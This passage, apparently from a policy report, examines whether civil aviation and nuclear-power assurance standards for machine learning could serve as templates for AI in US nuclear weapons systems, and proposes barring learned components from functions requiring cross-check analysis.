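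Even shutting down a reactor has drawbacks. The three nuclear regulators describe a hypothetical AI that reduces maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection systems have to act more often than their designers intended. Nobody would have classed the maintenance software as critical, and a weapons programme could likewise fail to see that a tool that decides which parts to inspect is critical.

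The largest difference between these civil fields and nuclear weapons is that weapon systems face an enemy. SAE International and EUROCAE's committee left information security out of the first edition, and EUROCAE lists a separate report on it that is still a draft. In Paul and colleagues' example, the requirement for training data covers only "non-adversarial" variations in the images, but cross-check analysis has to look for deliberate sabotage. An operating domain also gives less assurance when an opponent can choose the conditions. A weakness that appears once in a million landings adds little to the risk in civil flying, but an enemy who discovered a weakness in a target-recognition network could create the conditions for it every time.

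Despite these differences, the civil texts would be a usable template for much of the work around weapons. The draft aviation standard covers frozen networks trained on labelled examples, the kind that also fits DAFMAN 91-119 most easily. For a vault alarm that calls people, or for software that schedules maintenance, officials could require a written operating domain, data for each part of it, separate test data and a record of every training step. Without a template, each programme office would have to work out for itself what evidence is needed.

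EASA considers that a tool may need no approval of its own if people verify all its output fully and independently. The same principle would apply to weapon code that a language model wrote and verifiers reviewed.

The case against applying the civil rules near a Critical Signal is that they do not cover functions that critical. The draft standard excludes levels A and B, the level A example is hypothetical, and the nuclear regulators expect that some failures would be so serious that operators would struggle to justify using AI at all. A programme office that cited aviation practice to support a network in the arming chain would be relying on rules that exclude the equivalent use in aviation. The exclusion may not be permanent, since the committee presents its approach as incremental and plans a second edition covering more kinds of machine learning, but its published plans do not commit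 it to a higher limit on criticality.

The limit itself may be the most useful thing for the Air Force to borrow. A future edition of DAFMAN 91-119 could bar learned components from any function that requires cross-check analysis, with a narrow exception for networks small enough to test on every input. This rule would be easy to inspect and consistent with the most developed civil standard. It would not cover attack warning, which involves no Critical Signal. Attack warning would nonetheless belong at level A if officials graded it by the harm a failure could cause, as aviation engineers do.
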